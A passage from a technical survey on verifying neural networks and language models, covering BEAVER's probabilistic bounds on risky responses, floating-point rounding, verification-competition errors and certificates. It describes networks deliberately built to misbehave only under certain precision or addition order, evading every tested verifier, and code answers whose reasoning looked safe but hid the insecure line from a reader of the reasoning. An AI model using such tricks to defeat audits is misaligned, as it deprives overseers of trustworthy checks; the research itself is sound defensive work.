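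To assess a distribution of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts from it at random and count how many BEAVER classifies as risky. This count gives a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of the distribution that BEAVER would classify as risky.

The lower ends of the intervals, at 95% confidence, were:

| Task | Lowest of the five models | Highest of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 43% (Gemma-3-12B) | 48% (Qwen2.5-14B) |
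| Secure code | 27% (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | 46% (Llama-3.3-70B) |
| Toxicity | 14% (Qwen3-4B) | 90% (Gemma-3-12B) |

The 42% in the previous section is therefore the privacy result, rounded down, and does not apply to the other two tasks. The privacy intervals overlap, so these tests do not show that one model leaks less than another.

The upper end of each interval limits only the share of prompts that BEAVER can identify as risky. Open prompts count as not risky, so the true share may be higher. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, the published interval runs from 29% to 40%. If all 143 open prompts were also risky, the share in the sample would be 82%, and the upper end would be about 86%. The evidence is therefore consistent with any share from 29% to 86%.

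These distributions consist of hostile system prompts attached to requests that other researchers chose for provoking failures, so the percentages do not estimate how often ordinary users would see a violation.

### Longer responses

Sixteen tokens are enough for an email address and 32 for a line or two of code, but a chatbot's answer is often hundreds of tokens long. If the model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 at every step, even the most probable sequence has a probability below 0.001 after 66 tokens, so a search with a tolerance of 0.001 stops before completing any longer response. At 0.99 per token, the limit is just under 700 tokens. Unless the oracle can judge most responses before they are complete, the interval for a long answer stays close to [0, 1].

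Cutting responses off avoids this problem but weakens the claim. BEAVER treats a response that reaches the length limit as complete. With a limit of 32 tokens, a response that turns abusive on the 40th token counts as acceptable. "Safe" in the table therefore means safe up to the limit. This restriction matters less for the secure-code task than for most others, because the insecure line comes directly after the prompt.

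Searching is even harder for models that write out their reasoning, since the reasoning can be far longer than the answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled a chain of reasoning at random, fixed it, and searched the tree of possible answers that follow it. They did this for two models, with 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task, to test whether a safe-looking chain leads to a safe answer.

For toxicity, only 6 of 103 chains that decided to refuse led to a risky answer for one model, and 9 of 301 for the other. But because a refusal can be worded in many ways, BEAVER could prove the answer safe for only 45 of these chains for the first model and 1 for the second, and it left most of the others undecided. For code, 11 of 49 and 80 of 164 chains whose draft passed the security rules led to a risky answer. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure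 line, which appeared only in the answer. These cases do not show a model reasoning safely and then acting otherwise, but someone who read only the reasoning would still have missed the risk.

With one of the models, nine of the ten code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. Searching the answers that follow a single chain can therefore be misleading about how risky the prompt is.

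Wadhwa and colleagues name longer responses as the next step. Shrinking the tree of possible responses would require merging those that differ only in wording, the way a path condition groups all the inputs that follow one path. No method described here does that for a language model.

### Agents

An agent alternates between writing text and receiving results from tools, so its tree has branches that the model does not control. The token probabilities give the chance that the agent requests a certain web page, but not the chance that the page contains a malicious instruction. A search would therefore need a model of the agent's environment, and no such model exists for open-ended tools.

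Guarantees for agents have so far relied more on sampling. Wadhwa and colleagues cite *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025), which gives a statistical guarantee about how agents choose between tools.

Searching a single step looks more promising, because a tool call is often short. The shell example is a small version of this. For one exact history of messages and results, a search could bound the probability that the agent's next command deletes a file. But if the bound were 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, the combined bound would be 1, which is no guarantee, and each new history would require a new search.

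### Settings, access and the oracle

The main BEAVER results are for temperature 1 with no restriction on which tokens the sampler may pick, and other settings give different results. In the run that compared temperatures for Qwen3-4B on toxicity, 52 prompts were risky at temperature 1, 45 at 0.75, and 31 with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Lower temperatures also make the search easier because they concentrate the probability on fewer responses. Greedy decoding leaves only one response per prompt, so no prompt stayed open.

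Lowering the temperature can make a model less safe. Suppose that at temperature 1 the most likely first token has probability 4% and always leads to a violation, while thousands of less likely first tokens share the other 96% and lead to harmless responses. The prompt is safe at temperature 1 by the 10% standard, but greedy decoding will produce a violation every time. A developer therefore has to run the search with the settings that users will get.

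The search also requires the probabilities of many possible next tokens at every step. Developers can get these for their own models, and anyone can get them for a model with public weights. An outside auditor who can only send prompts to a commercial service usually cannot, and has to sample responses instead.

The result depends on the oracle, as it does for any method in this area. In an earlier set of runs on 318 prompts, lowering the Detoxify threshold from 0.8 to 0.4 raised the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 201 to 243. Both counts are correct for their thresholds, but neither measures how many prompts would lead to responses that people find toxic.

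Finally, repeating a search can give different results if the software running the model does not return exactly the same probabilities each time. When Wadhwa and colleagues ran a search twice with the same settings, this changed between 3 and 6 of the 300 results.

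## From the verified model to the running system

The small numerical differences that changed a few of BEAVER's results also matter for proofs. Most verifiers analyze a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network computes with limited precision, so a property correctly proved for the real-number network can be false of the deployed one.

### Rounding and the order of addition

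A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits, so the computer rounds the result of almost every operation to the nearest number it can store. Just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴), it can store only even numbers. A sum of three terms can therefore depend on the order of addition:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the exact subtotal is 16,777,217, which the computer rounds to 16,777,216, so the 1 disappears. With 64-bit numbers, both orders give 1.

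Each unit in a large network adds up hundreds or thousands of products. The annual verification competition distributes its networks in the ONNX file format, which does not fix the order of these additions, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and even the number of inputs the system processes together.

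Rounding can also break a property of a single function. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), always rises as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. Storable numbers are twice as far apart just above 16 as just below it, so the computer has to round the denominator from 16.00000286 up to 16.00000381. The denominator then grows proportionally more than the numerator, and the quotient falls. Manino and colleagues checked 115 basic properties of mathematical and activation functions against every possible 32-bit input, and 29 of them failed.

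### Networks that respond to the machine

These errors are usually tiny, but someone can design a network that amplifies them. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of the real-number network, and practically sound if it is also true of the network as it runs. They made altered versions of a handwritten-digit classifier that change their answers under certain numerical conditions, such as a particular precision or order of addition. Depending on the conditions, the altered networks label either 98.11% or 0.11% of test images correctly. One of them, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, mislabelled almost every image when it processed one at a time but worked normally when it processed ten at a time.

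Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. Several of the verifiers use CROWN-style bounds, and several use mixed-integer programs. A verifier passed if it certified none of the images as robust.

| What the network responds to | Settings in which it misbehaved | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
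| Order of addition (easiest to detect) | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition (harder) | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition (hardest) | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Every verifier was therefore vulnerable. The precision result is the most convincing, because changing from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers is common and reliably changed the network's behaviour. The last row is weaker evidence, since that network didn't misbehave in any of the eight settings. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, because it is very hard to work out every order of addition a complex system might use.

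Unlike the backdoors in the section on random samples, which respond to a secret input, these networks respond to the machine they run on. An auditor whose computer differs from the customer's could therefore test every possible input and find nothing wrong.

Szász and colleagues credit Jia and Rinard with an earlier attack on verification, from 2021, that works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. In the same year, Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding errors inside the verifier's own solver, and three of the eight verifiers in the newer study still fail that test. The newer attacks can work even when the verifier makes no arithmetic mistake, because a result that is correct for the real-number network may not hold for the deployed one.

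The experiment does not show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network, but Manino and colleagues provide a little evidence. They translated two of the competition's benchmarks into C code and replayed the known counterexamples. For 2 of the 208 properties with counterexamples, none of the counterexamples worked in the C version. This suggests that such cases are uncommon, at least for small networks, but replaying counterexamples cannot show whether any proved properties fail in the C version.

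### Wrong verdicts in the competition

When tools in the annual competition disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found for the first time that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore published two rankings, one that counts a counterexample only if it violates the property with no tolerance when replayed, and one that allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

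| Tool | Score (exact) | Score (tolerance) | Wrong or unsupported answers (exact) | Wrong or unsupported answers (tolerance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

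The choice of rule changed the final order only for NNV and nnenum, which swapped fifth and sixth place, but the number of wrong or unsupported answers rose from 62 to 495. Most came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and reports a property as proven if it finds no violation. These reports are not proofs, and SobolBox's developer describes them as "high-confidence but unsound".

The other tools' errors are more worrying. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV reported 190 of the 200 properties as proven and ranked first under the exact rule. With the tolerance, counterexamples from other tools contradicted 19 of those answers, and NNV came last. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these errors. Under the exact rule, NNV got credit for 190 proofs and alpha-beta-CROWN for 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 of the 200 properties counted as both proven and violated.

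Benchmarks with known answers avoid the need to choose between tools. SoundnessBench, which alpha-beta-CROWN's developers contributed, has 50 properties that are all false, with counterexamples that are hard to find using standard attacks. NeuralSAT reported 12 of them as proven, and CORA reported 18. These wrong proofs earned points under the exact rule, but each lost 150 points when the tolerance was applied. The organisers plan to explore using known answers as the reference.

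The SAT ReLU benchmark, which encodes lists of logical clauses, also has known answers. The organisers counted 33 of SobolBox's answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, and none from the six other tools. The verdicts were the same under both rules, as expected, because a solution consists of zeros and ones and the network's weights are small whole numbers, so every machine computes the same outputs. The benchmark is therefore good at catching logic errors but would probably miss rounding errors.

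### Rounding outwards

A verifier must also account for rounding in its own calculations. Interval analysis does this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the range always contains the real-number result. Szász and colleagues prove that the range also contains the deployed network's result if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order as the network, with the same precision and rounding rule.

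The three-term sum shows why the order matters. If the verifier starts with 16,777,216 + 1, outward rounding puts the subtotal between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, and the final range, 0 to 2, contains both possible answers, 0 and 1. If it starts with 16,777,216 − 16,777,216, no step needs rounding, and the final range contains only 1. A machine that adds the 1 before subtracting returns 0, which is outside that range.

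Sorting the numbers by size before adding them does not always give the lowest possible sum, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard. They expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the deployed system, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier copies. The customer might then have to give up some of the speed of parallel hardware and repeat the proof for each new platform.

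A looser bound avoids the search for the worst order. By a standard result in numerical analysis, the rounding error in a 32-bit sum of n numbers is at most about

(n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (the sum of their absolute values)

whatever the order. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, this is about 0.006. A verifier could add up these errors through the network and prove that the correct label always wins by more than the total. The proof would then cover every order of addition at that precision.

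For the three-term sum, the bound is about 4, although the result is only 0 or 1. A network that relies on huge numbers cancelling out would therefore need a wide margin, and the proof would usually fail, as it should. But the proof also fails for networks that don't rely on this when their margin is thin. At lower precision, it may fail for nearly all of them. In the common 16-bit format with 11 significant bits, the bound for the same 1,000 numbers is about 49.

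### Proofs that a separate program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but when a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, users usually have to trust it. The verifier could instead write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it.

For the two-unit network and the property y ≤ 2.5, the proof would list the three cases that branch and bound settled: unit 1 off, unit 1 on with unit 2 off, and both units on. For each case, it would also list the inequalities to add and their multipliers. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and repeats the additions with exact fractions. It does not search, so it can be short enough for people to inspect closely. But the proof needs an entry for each case, so a search that settled a million cases would produce a million entries.

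Kaulen and colleagues cite growing research on checkable proofs, including work by NeuralSAT's developers, and set a long-term goal of requiring them from competitors. A checker would have caught the false proofs on SoundnessBench, but not the networks whose behavior depends on numerical precision or the order of operations, because even a correct proof about real numbers does not cover that behavior.

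In the competition for ordinary software, verifiers already have to support many of their verdicts with a "witness" that a separate program, called a validator, can confirm, according to Beyer and Strejček's *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*. In 2026, the organisers ran 16 validators for C programs on 229,118 generated witnesses. They also cut the time limit for checking a witness of correctness from 15 minutes to 5, to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem was to solve. But the competition does not yet support witnesses of correctness in its categories for arrays and floating-point numbers, and a neural network's code consists largely of arrays of floating-point numbers.

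### Integer networks

Developers often quantise a network, which means converting its values to small whole numbers, typically of 8 bits, so that it runs faster and fits on cheaper hardware. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as no subtotal becomes too large to store. Szász and colleagues mention a related format, fixed-point arithmetic, as a possible route to practically sound verification because its rounding error has a known limit.

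The quantised network is a different function from the original, so it needs its own proof, which can be harder to find. After each layer, the network typically scales its sums back down to 8 bits and rounds them. This turns the rising half of each ReLU into a staircase with more than a hundred steps. Fixing a unit as on no longer makes it linear, so branch and bound may have to split it repeatedly.

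The problem is decidable because there are finitely many inputs, but a 28 by 28 image with 8-bit pixels has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible values, too many to check one by one. Verification is still NP-hard for networks quantised to integers, because the units that encode logical clauses need only whole numbers. Manino and colleagues cite indications that reasoning about exact bits is a fundamentally harder problem than verifying with real numbers.

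### Checking the C code

The most direct remedy is to verify the program that will run. Bounded model checking suits the C code of a feed-forward network because the network's architecture fixes the length of every loop. The code loops over the layers, the units in each layer and the inputs to each unit, and none of these counts depends on the data. The checker can therefore unroll every loop to its full length, whereas unrolling the three-bit counter for four turns left the fifth unchecked. If the checker finds no violation in the fully unrolled program, it has proved the property for every run. The tool can also confirm that the unrolling is complete by checking that no loop would continue after its last copy.

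The method is therefore complete in principle, but the formulas are enormous. An ACAS Xu network performs about 13,000 multiplications, each of a variable by a constant. In real arithmetic, each multiplication adds one term to a linear constraint, but in 32-bit arithmetic it can become thousands of constraints on individual bits.

Manino and colleagues tested current tools on their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which contains 912 C programs, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Of these, 450 satisfy their property and 462 violate it. Where possible, they established the right answers by construction or by trying every input, but for some networks from the verification competition they had to rely on results from real-number verifiers.

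Eight established software verifiers were tested with 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, they gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so roughly one in five of their answers was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Many of the programs call mathematical functions such as the exponential, whose exact results can differ between C libraries. Giving the verifiers the source code of these functions improved the results only slightly.

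These results come mainly from the 2024 versions of the tools. Most had improved dramatically since 2023, after the first version of the benchmark came out. The second version was added to the software competition in 2026 and has had a more moderate effect so far. All the researchers help develop ESBMC, one of the eight tools, but they ran it without changes.

Current tools either handle millions of parameters in real arithmetic or verify the exact program but rarely handle more than one layer. Even a proof about the C code assumes that the compiler preserves the order of operations. Some compilers can be set to rearrange sums for speed, and the proof would not cover a program compiled that way.

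### Changes that void a certificate

A certificate applies to one configuration of the whole system. Several routine changes can invalidate it without causing an error message or a visible drop in accuracy.

Further training changes the network's weights and produces a different function, so the old proof no longer applies. The property, the input set and a control envelope like those VerSAILLE uses can stay the same, but someone has to run the verifier on the new weights.

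Moving from 32-bit to 16-bit precision changes both the stored weights and the rounding of every operation. A new graphics processor, an updated library or a different batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, even if the precision stays the same.

**Altered preprocessing.** Suppose a camera takes pictures of 280 by 280 pixels, and software shrinks them to 28 by 28 for a classifier that is provably robust within a radius of 0.1. If the software averages each block of 100 pixels, changing one camera pixel from black to white moves one network input by 0.01, which the proof covers. If an update keeps only one pixel from each block, the same change can move an input by 1. The proof about the classifier is still valid, but it no longer covers that change to the picture. Text systems have the same problem. A new embedding model moves every sentence to a different point, so boxes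 drawn for the old model no longer correspond to the same sentences. A new tokeniser changes which suffixes erase-and-check can remove.

A bound on a language model's responses holds for a particular temperature, length limit and rule for picking tokens. If any of these changes, the bound no longer applies, even if the weights stay the same. The system prompt is part of the input, so a bound for one exact prompt also stops applying when the system prompt changes.

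A certificate should name the exact files and settings it covers. An ordinary program can then compute a cryptographic hash of the weights, the tokeniser and the preprocessing code, and refuse to start the system if any hash or setting differs from the certificate. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. This check takes little computation, but it cannot detect a change in anything the certificate omits, such as the batch size if nobody thought to list it.
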